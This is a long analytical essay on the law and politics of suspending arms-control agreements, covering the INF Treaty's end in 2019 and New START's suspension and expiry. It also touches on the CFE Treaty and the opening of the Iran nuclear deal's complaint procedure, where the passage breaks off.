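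The parties that suspended the treaty still have a duty not to obstruct its resumption, although according to Just Security it is unclear what this requires in practice. Several have tied their return to Russia's return or to the end of the war. Russia would find it difficult to rejoin because the 1990 text has no accession clause. Unless the remaining 29 parties agreed to treat its withdrawal as reversible, they would probably have to amend the treaty, and any one of them could block an amendment.

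## The treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 2014 to 2019

In February 2019 the United States suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on the ground that Russia was in material breach. It gave notice of withdrawal on the same day, and Russia announced its own suspension. When the United States suspended the CFE Treaty in 2023, it relied instead on changed circumstances.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers, but did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to *U.S. Withdrawal From the INF Treaty* (Hurd and Chachko, 2018). Because the treaty allowed none of these missiles, an accuser only had to establish how far one type of missile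 could fly, without counting how many the other side had.

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, thirteen years after it entered into force. After that, each side had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence, and could publish little of what it learned without revealing how it had learned it.

### The American case on the 9M729

In July 2014 the State Department reported that Russia had violated its duty not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. The report did not name the missile or cite any evidence. American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008 and had raised it with Russia in 2013, but they did not publish the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, until late 2017.

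In November 2018, Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave the fullest explanation of the alleged violation before the treaty ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) summarises his account. The treaty let a party test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said that Russia had first flown the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and had then flown the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Either kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

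This argument works only if both launchers fired the same missile. If Russia had tested a long-range naval missile from the fixed launcher and a short-range army missile from the truck, it would not have violated the treaty. The United States never published data that would let an outsider determine which had happened. It said it had told Russia much more, including the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, so Russia could hardly claim not to know which missile was meant. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* reports that the State Department released a longer public account on 22 August 2019, but the treaty had ended twenty days earlier.

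The NATO allies gradually moved towards the American view. They first said that, without a credible answer from Russia, a violation was "the most plausible assessment". By December 2018 they supported the American claim that Russia was in material breach of the treaty.

In 2014 the United States had called Russia's conduct only a "violation", the word it had used about the Krasnoyarsk radar. The treaty lawyer Duncan Hollis gave the likely reason that July in *Is Violating "Serious Obligations" of the INF Treaty the same as its "Material Breach"?* (Opinio Juris). A material breach entitles the victim to suspend or end the treaty, and the Obama administration wanted to do neither because it hoped to keep Russia bound. Calling the conduct a violation still left room for countermeasures, which do not require a material breach. Hollis inferred this from the wording, and the State Department may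 simply have used its usual term. But the administration continued to observe the treaty and ask Russia to return to it, which fits his explanation.

### Russia's denial and its counter-charges

Russia denied violating the treaty. After the United States published the missile's designation, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but described it as an upgraded missile for its short-range Iskander-M system. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

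That test proves little, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel, and an observer cannot tell from one flight whether the tank was full. On 23 January 2019 Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists, and said that the missile was slightly longer than an older model only because it held a larger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range from a canister on display. They were right, but even if Russia had complied with the treaty, it would have struggled to prove it without an agreed inspection procedure.

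Russia also accused the United States of three violations:

- **Target missiles.** The United States tested its missile defences against ballistic missiles of intermediate range, which Russia called banned missiles under another name. The American answer was that the treaty allowed launches of existing booster stages for research.
- **Armed drones.** The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies mostly by aerodynamic lift. Russia said that a large armed drone fitted this description. The United States replied that a drone is an aircraft, which comes back.
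- **Launchers in Romania and Poland.** American missile-defence sites there used a land-based version of the Mk-41, a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. Russia said that this made it a banned launcher. The United States said that the land version lacked the equipment to fire a Tomahawk and had never done so.

Russia's complaint about launchers was its most serious, because an outside observer cannot see what a closed launch tube contains. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 on land. The test made Russia's worry about what the launcher could do look more reasonable, but it was not evidence that the site in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

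### Sixty days, then six months

The treaty ended in this order:

- On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave. He cited Russia's violation and also China, which was not a party and was building missiles of this range.
- On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach. He said that the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to "full and verifiable compliance".
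- On 15 January 2019 the two governments met in Geneva and failed to agree.
- On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation too.
- On 4 March Putin signed an order putting the Russian suspension into effect, and the Russian parliament passed a law on it in June.
- On 2 August the American withdrawal took effect and the treaty ended.

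The United States needed to suspend the treaty as well as withdraw from it, because withdrawal would not release it for another six months and suspension alone would have left it a party indefinitely. After the Soviet collapse, the treaty had five active parties, namely the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Under Article 60, one party acting alone can suspend a treaty of this kind after a breach but cannot terminate it. Xiouri, in *Some Remarks on the US Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, presumes that this is why Washington used the withdrawal clause in Article XV.

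Suspending the treaty while giving notice of withdrawal also removed most of the value of the notice period. Negotiators include such a period to give the other side time to adjust or to change the leaving state's mind, but a state that suspends on the first day gives up its duties at once. Aljahani (2020), in *Legality of Suspension of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, notes that Article XV did not provide for suspension during the notice period. He accepts that the general law of treaties could still allow it, as the International Court's Namibia opinion suggests. The United States could argue that a notice period protects parties that comply with the treaty, and that Russia was not complying.

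### Two suspensions of one treaty

It is hard to see how both suspensions could have done legal work. When a state lawfully suspends a treaty, it releases its partners from their duties towards it as well as itself. What followed from this in 2019 depends on who had already broken the treaty by February:

- Suppose that Russia had committed a material breach and the United States had not. The American suspension was then lawful, and it released Russia from its duties towards the United States. Russia had nothing left to suspend in that relationship. It also had no new grievance, as Xiouri notes, since a lawful suspension is not a breach.
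- Suppose that Russia had not committed a material breach. The American suspension was then unlawful, and probably a material breach in itself, because the United States was refusing to perform the whole treaty. Russia could have suspended in reply, even if its complaints about launchers and drones were unfounded.
- Suppose that both had committed material breaches. Each could then point to the other's, but the American suspension came first and, if it was valid, again left the Russian one with little to do. Russia could object that a state in breach should not benefit from its partner's breach. The International Court did hold Hungary's own earlier breach against it in the Danube case.

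Under the first supposition, Russia's suspension could still have mattered to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, to which Russia was still bound. But Article 60 gives this right to any party "other than the defaulting State", so if the American charge was true, Russia could not invoke the article in response to a lawful American suspension.

The United States added to the confusion by saying that it had suspended "its obligations" while continuing, for the next six months, to demand that Russia destroy its missiles. Xiouri points out that if the United States thought only Russia was still bound, it was not suspending the treaty in the sense of the Vienna Convention.

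A countermeasure would have suited the demand that Russia return to compliance better, because it would have left Russia bound by the treaty. But the State Department relied on material breach, and a countermeasure would not have excused the United States from its obligations to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which it had not accused of any violation.

Even the treaty's end is hard to classify. Russia declared it terminated for all five parties, but one party's withdrawal does not normally end a treaty among the rest. The CFE Treaty, for example, survived Russia's withdrawal. Xiouri suggests that Belarus and Ukraine, which made statements similar to Russia's, may have ended the intermediate-range treaty with Russia by consent. In practice, a treaty on these missiles had little purpose without the United States.

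### Custom and the Convention's procedure

The United States gave 60 days' warning, although the Vienna Convention requires at least three months except in cases of special urgency. Aljahani suggests that Washington must have considered the breach urgent. That is hard to reconcile with an accusation over four years old, although Russia had started deploying the missile in the meantime. Russia gave the other parties no time to object. In his order, Putin referred to the need for "urgent measures", but Russia had been complaining about American drones and launchers for years.

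Waiting another month would not have satisfied the Convention, because Russia rejected the accusation. If its denial in December 2018 counted as an objection, the two sides would have had twelve months to seek a settlement before either could start conciliation. Those twelve months would have ended in December 2019, four months after the treaty had ended. A state can therefore withdraw from a treaty with a six-month withdrawal clause faster than it can suspend it by the full procedure.

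The State Department avoided the Convention by invoking "customary international law". *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), a note from the American Society of International Law, quotes its statement. The legal scholar Hagiwara argues that the United States could suspend the treaty under customary law without following the Convention's procedure. The European Court of Justice's *Racke* ruling on Article 65 supports this argument.

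Aljahani disagrees, arguing that even a minimum notice period may now be customary law and that the International Court has never held that any provision of the Convention is not. The second point is weak, since a court's silence about a rule does not make it custom. Aljahani also doubts whether the United States gave written notice or said which provisions Russia had broken. Xiouri replies that the American embassy delivered a diplomatic note on 4 December and that the United States identified Articles I, IV and VI as the provisions concerned.

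States have in the past suspended treaty obligations outside any set procedure. Zelenovskaya, Matorina and Fomenko (2023), in *Exceptio Non Adimpleti Contractus and a Problem of Overinclusiveness in International Law*, describe how the United States suspended the extradition clause of a treaty with Britain in 1876, after Britain had released two fugitives. Britain resumed performance within six months, and so did the United States. They class this as a use of the defence of the unperformed contract, which lets a state withhold its side of an exchange until the other delivers.

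Some lawyers accept that a state has a defence for not performing a treaty if the other party breached it first, but they consider the defence dangerous because it has no procedural conditions and a state can use it to escape a treaty that has become inconvenient. James Crawford, who led the International Law Commission's later work on state responsibility, refused to codify it for fear of "escalating non-compliance", and eventually concluded that Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties left no room for it. The events of 2019 support his worry. The United States and Russia each said it was responding to the other's earlier breach, and under a broad version of the defence both could have stopped performing without anyone establishing which accusation was true.

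### Who may suspend under American law

The American constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not specify who may suspend or end one. In November 2001 the Justice Department advised, in *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty*, that the president could suspend articles of that treaty with or without Russia's agreement. This was the executive branch's opinion of its own powers, and it does not bind the courts.

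The courts have avoided the related issue of termination. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court declined to decide the case. Four justices considered it a political question, and a fifth thought it had come to the Court too early. Hurd and Chachko report a broad consensus, based mostly on practice and congressional inaction, that presidents may terminate treaties alone.

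Congress helped Trump in this case. In its defence act for 2019, it required him to say whether Russia was in material breach and expressed the view that the United States was "legally entitled to suspend" the treaty. A year earlier, a House bill would have gone further by ending the ban's binding force in domestic law once the president confirmed that Russia had the missile, but the final text left this out. Because Congress had endorsed suspension without mentioning withdrawal, a lawyer could argue that it had implicitly withheld its approval of the latter, but no court ruled on that argument.

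### Whether the 60-day demand could have worked

Under Pompeo's demand, Russia could in principle have saved the treaty by destroying every 9M729, along with its launchers and related equipment, and letting the United States confirm it. In Geneva, Russia instead reportedly offered to display the missile and show that it could not reach the banned range, if the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused. Its chief negotiator, Andrea Thompson, said that inspecting the missile would not confirm its range.

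There are reasons to doubt that any such deadline would have produced compliance. Russia would have had to admit to five years of false denials and scrap a weapon it had already deployed with several battalions. The two governments would also have had to invent a way to verify the destruction, since the treaty's inspections had ended long before. The Soviet Union took six years to give up even the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar.

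Russia also disliked the treaty. According to Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response*, Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov reportedly raised a possible Russian withdrawal with his American counterpart in 2005, and he called the treaty a relic of the Cold War in 2006. Putin complained in 2013 that nearly all of Russia's neighbours were developing intermediate-range missiles. Threatening to end the treaty puts little pressure on a government that would like to be rid of it, particularly if the accuser then takes the blame. The threat of new American missiles might have put more pressure on Russia, but the United States had none ready and no ally had publicly agreed to host them.

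Trump's October announcement weakened the demand further. He said that the United States would leave, and only later set terms for staying. One of his reasons was China, which Russia could do nothing about. A Russian official could reasonably have concluded that the United States would withdraw whatever Russia did. Trump's statement of 1 February said that the withdrawal would go ahead "unless Russia comes back into compliance", so the offer may have been sincere, but Russia had little reason to count on it.

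The demand was more useful within NATO. European governments were reportedly dismayed in October, but by February the alliance's secretary general said that all the allies fully supported the American decision. Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany called the treaty's collapse "really bad news" but unavoidable after years of Russian violations. The 60 days gave the United States time to consult its allies and make its case, which may have been the deadline's main purpose.

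A longer or more generous offer might also have failed. The Obama administration had complained since 2013, and two meetings of the treaty's consultative body, in 2016 and 2017, settled nothing. The Trump administration had imposed sanctions on companies that helped make the missile. But the United States never tested whether Russia would allow a serious technical examination in exchange for access to the site in Romania.

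### Missiles and a moratorium after 2019

After the American withdrawal, Putin said that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there, and invited the United States to do the same. NATO governments quickly rejected the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. The United States had told its allies that Russia had four battalions equipped with the missile, and outside analysts think that Russia may since have formed a fifth.

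In October 2020, Putin proposed mutual inspections, according to *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025). Russia would show that it had no 9M729 missiles in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and the United States would open its sites in Romania and Poland to inspectors. In January 2022, the United States said it was willing to discuss limits on intermediate-range missiles and transparency measures. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the United States ended the talks.

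Both countries kept building missiles and launchers. The US Army sent its Typhon launcher, which uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire the Tomahawk, to the Philippines for exercises in 2024 and to Australia in July 2025. The United States also announced in 2024 that it would deploy Typhon and a longer-range hypersonic weapon in Germany, though by July 2025 it was reviewing the plan. Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Jeffrey Lewis, 2025) estimates that the missile probably has a range of about 3,500 kilometres, which would put it well within the range the treaty had banned.

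On 4 August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. The Foreign Ministry blamed a Western build-up of "destabilizing missile capabilities" near Russia, according to Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025). Under the moratorium's original terms, an American launcher in the Philippines would have freed Russia to deploy missiles in that region but not in Europe. Russia's next known deployment was nevertheless in Europe, in Belarus. Its Defence Ministry released a video of Oreshnik launchers there on 30 December 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Belarus hosts nuclear-capable Russian missiles despite talk of US thaw*. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of a brigade equipped with the missile were in Belarus, according to Murdoch's *Russia deploys missile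 brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat* (2026).

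## New START, 2022 to 2026

When the United States and Russia suspended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both dropped its ban on those missiles. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it stopped verification but promised to keep to the treaty's limits. The treaty remained in that state for almost three years, until it expired.

Besides its three numerical limits, New START provided for up to 18 inspections a year by each side, data exchanges every March and September, and notifications in between. The last totals from each side, collected in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, show them close to different ceilings:

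| | Limit | Russia, September 2022 | United States, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,549 | 1,419 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 540 | 662 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 759 | 800 |

Under the treaty's limits, Russia could deploy only one more warhead. The United States could deploy 131 more but could not add a launcher. American doubts about Russia were later mainly about warheads, and Russia's main accusation against the United States was about launchers and bombers.

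### From the pandemic to the suspension

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In mid-2021 they began discussing how to resume them but could not agree. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia it intended to carry out an inspection. Within a day Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt, citing a clause in the treaty's protocol.

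Russia said that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States, so only the Americans could have carried out inspections. The State Department replied that the sanctions "don't prevent Russian inspectors" from doing their work, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. The department also argued that the clause covered specific conditions at a specific site, but Russia had exempted every site without naming such conditions at any.

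The American reading of the clause is more convincing, because if a party could close all its sites indefinitely, the other would have no real right to inspect them. Russia's practical complaint is harder to judge. Russia had not announced an inspection in the United States since 25 February 2020, so nobody found out whether its inspectors could have got there.

The treaty's consultative commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo in late November. Bugos (2023) reports in *Russia Suspends New START* that Russia called off the session shortly before it was to start, on orders from "the political level". The protocol required the two sides to meet within 45 days of the date first proposed, but Russia refused to reschedule.

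In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had failed to comply with its obligations on inspections and the commission meeting. It did not accuse Russia of exceeding any limit, and it said that Russia could return to compliance by admitting inspectors and attending the commission. On 8 February the Russian Foreign Ministry rejected the findings and reaffirmed Russia's "unwavering commitment" to the treaty. Putin announced the suspension thirteen days later. Under the Russian law of 28 February, only the president can decide to return, according to Bugos (2023) in *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension*.

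The reasons the ministry gave on 21 February built on those it had published on 8 February, so a newly discovered breach does not seem to explain the suspension. In Bugos (2023), *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, the researcher Andrey Baklitskiy calls the suspension "a political decision" that followed from bad relations. A government with political motives may still have a valid legal claim.

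### Russia's claim of an American breach

Russia's most specific charge was that the United States had improperly removed more than 100 weapons from the treaty's count. In May 2021 the Russian Foreign Ministry had put the number at 101, as The New Daily (2021) reported. It consisted of 56 launchers on submarines, 41 heavy bombers and four underground silos:

$$56 + 41 + 4 = 101$$

If all of these still counted, the American total in March 2023 would have been 901 instead of 800.

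A party could remove a weapon from the count by destroying it or converting it so that it could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes these rules as far less demanding than those in the 1991 treaty. Russia said it could not confirm that the converted launchers and bombers had lost their nuclear role. It also accused the United States of removing some weapons from the count by renaming them, an accusation that probably refers to the silos.

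Russia might care whether the bomber conversions could be undone because each bomber counted as one warhead but could carry a maximum of 16 to 20 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. If the United States could restore all 41 bombers, they would add 41 warheads to its total under the treaty but could carry between 656 and 820 weapons.

In *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023), the U.S. State Department responded that U.S. procedures left the converted launchers and bombers unable to employ nuclear weapons, that the United States had shown them to Russia as the treaty required, and that Russia was free to inspect them. The United States had also agreed to extra voluntary measures for the submarine launchers.

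This answer does not prove that the conversions were irreversible, but Russia was in a weak position to make that objection. By February 2023 it was refusing to take part in inspections, which could have examined the converted weapons, or in the commission, where technical experts could have discussed the procedures.

If Russia had the facts right, its legal claim was serious, because the ceiling of 800 was surely essential to the treaty's purpose. But Russia had already raised similar concerns when it agreed in February 2021 to extend the treaty for five years, and it published the figure of 101 only three months later. An American lawyer could argue that Russia had accepted the situation and lost any right to suspend the treaty over it. A Russian lawyer would reply that Russia had protested repeatedly, and that extending a treaty does not mean accepting the other side's violations.

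The Russian Foreign Ministry also gave broader reasons:

- **Ukraine.** The United States wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia, which contradicted the preamble's language about mutual trust and indivisible security. The ministry called this a fundamental change of circumstances.
- **Missile defence.** Russia had declared when it joined that the treaty could last only if the United States did not expand its missile defences, and the United States was expanding them.
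- **Attacks on bases.** Ukraine had attacked Russian sites covered by the treaty, with what Russia said was American help, while Washington was demanding access to the same sites.

The first two grounds are legally weak. Hostile relations did not change what the treaty required Russia to count, report or show, and the United States could answer that Russia's invasion had caused much of the hostility. A declaration one party makes when joining a treaty does not by itself restrict the other party's missile defences.

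The complaint about the bases has more practical force. A government at war might reasonably fear that what inspectors saw would reach its enemy. Western governments had the same worry about Belarus under the conventional forces treaty. The State Department replied that inspections did not threaten Russian security and that the treaty let the host protect its sites. But even a good security reason to postpone visits to a few bases would not justify closing every site or ending the exchange of data.

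Russia later said in the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) that several American steps "together constituted a material breach". However, acts that individually violate no provision do not add up to a violation, so the legal claim still depends mostly on the 101 launchers and bombers.

The United States told Russia in a diplomatic note on 14 March 2023 that the suspension was legally invalid. It denied any American breach and said the war did not excuse Russia from carrying out the treaty.

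### Limits without verification

After the suspension, Russia sent no data updates or notifications under the treaty, admitted no inspectors and attended no commission meetings. When the United States proposed an emergency session in March 2023, Russia promptly refused. It continued to announce launches of long-range missiles under a separate 1988 agreement.

Russia had good reasons to keep the numerical limits anyway, since they protected it too. Bugos cites an estimate by Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists that both countries' deployed strategic forces would roughly double if they loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers could carry. The United States would then have more deployable strategic warheads than Russia. Russia's Foreign Ministry said in 2026 that the limits had continued to reduce risks.

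The promise restricted Russia mainly on warheads. Russia had 1,549 of them, almost at the limit, while its 540 deployed missiles and bombers were far below their ceiling. The warhead limit is also the hardest to check from outside, because satellites can photograph silos, submarines and bombers but cannot easily show how many warheads a missile carries.

Russia considered its promise to stay within the treaty's limits voluntary, while the United States held that the treaty still bound Russia. This disagreement made no practical difference as long as Russia stayed within the limits. If Russia had openly deployed 1,700 warheads in 2024, it would have called this a change of policy, while the United States would have called it a violation of the treaty.

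### The American countermeasures

The United States waited until Russia's next data update was due before it withheld anything. It then took four measures, which the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes:

- **Data.** On 30 March 2023, after confirming that Russia would not send its update, the United States withheld its own. In mid-May it published its totals under the three limits, a small part of what it would have sent Russia.
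- **Notifications.** From 1 June it stopped telling Russia about changes in the status or location of its missiles and launchers. It continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under agreements of 1988 and 1989.
- **Inspections.** Also as of 1 June, it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, refused pending applications and cancelled the standing clearances for their aircraft.
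- **Telemetry.** It said that it would not provide flight data from its missile tests. The treaty called for an exchange covering an agreed number of launches, and Russia would not meet to agree on a number.

The United States continued to observe the three numerical limits and its remaining obligations. It justified its countermeasures by saying that international law allows proportionate and reversible countermeasures to induce another state to comply. It said it had notified Russia in advance and would reverse the measures if Russia returned to compliance.

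The first two measures fit this basis well. Each withheld the same kind of information that Russia was already withholding, and the United States could easily resume sending it. The telemetry measure hardly needed a legal justification, because the State Department said the treaty did not require the United States to provide the data unilaterally.

The inspection measure was more awkward because the State Department had cited the Russian inspectors' valid visas in March as proof that nothing stopped them from coming, then revoked those visas in June. Russia lost little, since it had shown no interest in inspecting, but it could now point to a real American obstacle. The measure was still a proportionate response to Russia's refusal to admit any American inspectors.

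In June, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan gave a second purpose for the measures, which was to help ensure that Russia "does not receive benefits from a treaty they refuse to abide by". Under the law of countermeasures, the aim is to induce compliance, and Sullivan's remark sounds closer to the defence of the unperformed contract. A government can have both aims, though, and the American offer to reverse the measures is evidence that it sought compliance.

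The United States chose countermeasures rather than suspending the treaty, so it could continue to insist that Russia was bound by it. New START had only two parties, so the United States also avoided the difficulty it had faced with the other parties to the intermediate-range treaty.

The countermeasures did not bring Russia back into compliance. Russia had already chosen to do without American data and inspections, so withholding them put little new pressure on it. But if the United States had kept sending full data, as the NATO allies did for four years after Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, Russia would have kept most of New START's benefits without meeting its own obligations.

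### What the United States could tell about Russian warheads

American confidence in Russia's warhead numbers fell after the verification stopped, as the assessments for 2022 and 2024 show:

| | For 2022 | For 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of non-compliance | Two: inspections and the commission meeting | Five: the same, plus notifications, data updates and telemetry |
| The limit of 1,550 warheads | Russia was likely below it at the end of the year | Russia was probably close to it for much of the year and may at times have been slightly above it |
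| Larger violations | No significant activity above the limits | No large-scale activity above the limits, with high confidence |
| Threat to American national security | None found | None found |

Inspections had stopped before 2022, but Russia still sent notifications and data that year. By the end of 2024, its last declaration was more than two years old. The State Department said it lacked a baseline for its estimates and called the missing inspections and data "uniquely valuable" for judging whether Russia was within the treaty's limit.

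Notifications mattered because the number of deployed warheads changes constantly. If a submarine carrying 16 missiles with four warheads each enters long-term maintenance and the crew unloads the missiles, 64 warheads drop out of the count until the submarine is rearmed. A country that had 1,549 deployed warheads before the submarine was rearmed would then have 1,613, unless it had removed others first. Russia could have exceeded the limit this way for a few weeks without planning to build up its forces, and the United States would have found it hard to tell.

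Russia could have reduced these doubts without admitting inspectors, by discussing American concerns or providing information about them. In December 2024 it again said it intended to keep to the limits, but it declined to do either. Its government may have thought that answering would concede the American view that the treaty still bound Russia.

The loss of confidence was limited. The United States could still verify the warhead limit in 2024 by the older American standard of adequate verification, which concerned only militarily significant violations. It could not verify compliance to within a few dozen warheads, but with about 1,500 deployed on each side, a difference of that size would not have changed the balance much.

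### Expiry and its aftermath

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries voluntarily keep to the numerical ceilings for at least a year after New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry, the offer covered only the ceilings. It would have prolonged the arrangement of the previous two and a half years, when the limits stayed in place without treaty inspections or data to check them.

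According to Russia, the United States never formally replied to Putin. President Trump wanted China to join any new agreement, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China. China refused because its forces were much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, but it urged Washington to respond positively to Putin. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* reports these positions and adds that the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military contacts on the day the treaty expired.

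Accepting Putin's offer would have done the United States little harm in the short term, and each government could have used its own satellites to watch for a large build-up. The case against accepting was that the United States would have restricted itself for another year while China, which it also had to deter, continued to expand its arsenal. Accepting might also have suggested to Russia that it could keep American forces limited indefinitely without readmitting inspectors.

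When the treaty expired, Russia said that both sides were free to choose their next steps but that it would act responsibly. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. If it existed, it would have run until about August. On 5 August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had refused to hold a dialogue under current conditions.

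Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms-control negotiations (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Interfax, *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*). In late 2026, no agreement limited American or Russian long-range nuclear forces, and neither government had to tell the other how many warheads it deployed.

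### Did the suspension amount to withdrawal?

Russia called its step a suspension, but it never resumed verification. A critic could argue that a suspension that lasts until the treaty expires is effectively a withdrawal.

The critic has a good deal of evidence. Russia stopped nearly all verification for the treaty's last 35 months without giving the three months' notice that a withdrawal would have required. It also set conditions for returning that the United States was very unlikely to meet. According to Bugos, Putin wanted Washington to end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms-control talks.

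Russia's defenders could cite its pledge to keep to the treaty's limits, but that alone is not a sufficient defense, because a state can make the same pledge after leaving a treaty or after the treaty has ended. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits without any treaty in force.

The effect on the United States is better evidence that suspension differed from withdrawal. If Russia had given notice of withdrawal on 28 February 2023, New START would have ended in late May and released both countries from its limits. Instead, the United States remained legally bound for another 32 months after that. Some members of Congress wanted preparations to deploy more warheads, and the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, said that "all options must be on the table". The administration might have kept to the limits without a treaty, but that choice would have been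 harder to defend against such pressure.

Suspension also left open the possibility of resuming observance of the treaty, which withdrawal would have ended. In its February 2023 statement, Russia urged the United States to do nothing that might hinder resumption, a request that would have made little sense if the treaty were already finished.

The option to resume New START lost value over time because the treaty had a fixed end date. Russia's return in 2023 would have restored more than two years of inspections, but by January 2026 only a few weeks remained. The CFE Treaty has no end date, so parties that suspended it can still resume it years later. The United States had to choose its response in early 2023, when nobody could know that Russia would stay away until New START expired. It treated the treaty as still in force, which was reasonable while there was time to restore it.

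In effect, Russia left the verification system but, as far as anyone could tell, stayed within the treaty's limits. The treaty gave it no right to do this, because Article XIV let a party withdraw only from the treaty as a whole. Withdrawal would have freed the United States to deploy more warheads. By suspending the treaty instead, Russia kept the legal limits on American forces without having to admit American inspectors.

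## The Iran nuclear deal and its written procedure for ceasing to comply

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed a participant with an unresolved complaint to cease performing its commitments "in whole or in part" after a series of stages that each lasted a fixed number of days. New START had no clause that allowed Russia to stop inspections while keeping to the treaty's ceilings, as it did.

Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Its text calls Iran's nuclear measures "voluntary", and it was a political commitment rather than a treaty, so Article 60 of the Vienna Convention did not govern it. But Article 60(4) lets treaty negotiators write their own rules for responding to a breach, and the deal shows in detail what such rules might look like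 and how they might fail. It is not a legal precedent, because the participants wrote that it should not set one.

The rule on sanctions was legally binding, unlike Iran's nuclear limits. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records that the Council unanimously endorsed the deal six days after it was reached. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), which used the Council's power to bind every UN member, provided for lifting its earlier sanctions once inspectors had verified Iran's first steps and set out how those sanctions could return.

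The deal's main limits on Iran were on uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share, to a few per cent for most power stations and to about 90 per cent for weapons. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas, both for fifteen years. For ten years, it would also use no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, monitored Iran's compliance with these limits.

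### Three paragraphs and 65 days

In paragraph 26 of the deal, the European Union and the United States promised not to bring back the sanctions they were lifting. The paragraph also recorded Iran's warning that it would treat restored or new nuclear-related sanctions as grounds to cease performing its commitments, wholly or partly. The warning included no waiting period or procedure. But it was only Iran's statement, and the other participants never accepted it in writing.

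Paragraph 36 covered complaints in general, whether by Iran or against it:

1. The Joint Commission, on which all the participants sat, had 15 days to settle the matter.
2. If it failed, any participant could refer the complaint to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days. At the same time, or instead, either side could ask for an opinion from an advisory board, made up of one member from each side and an independent third. The opinion was not binding.
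3. The Joint Commission then had up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
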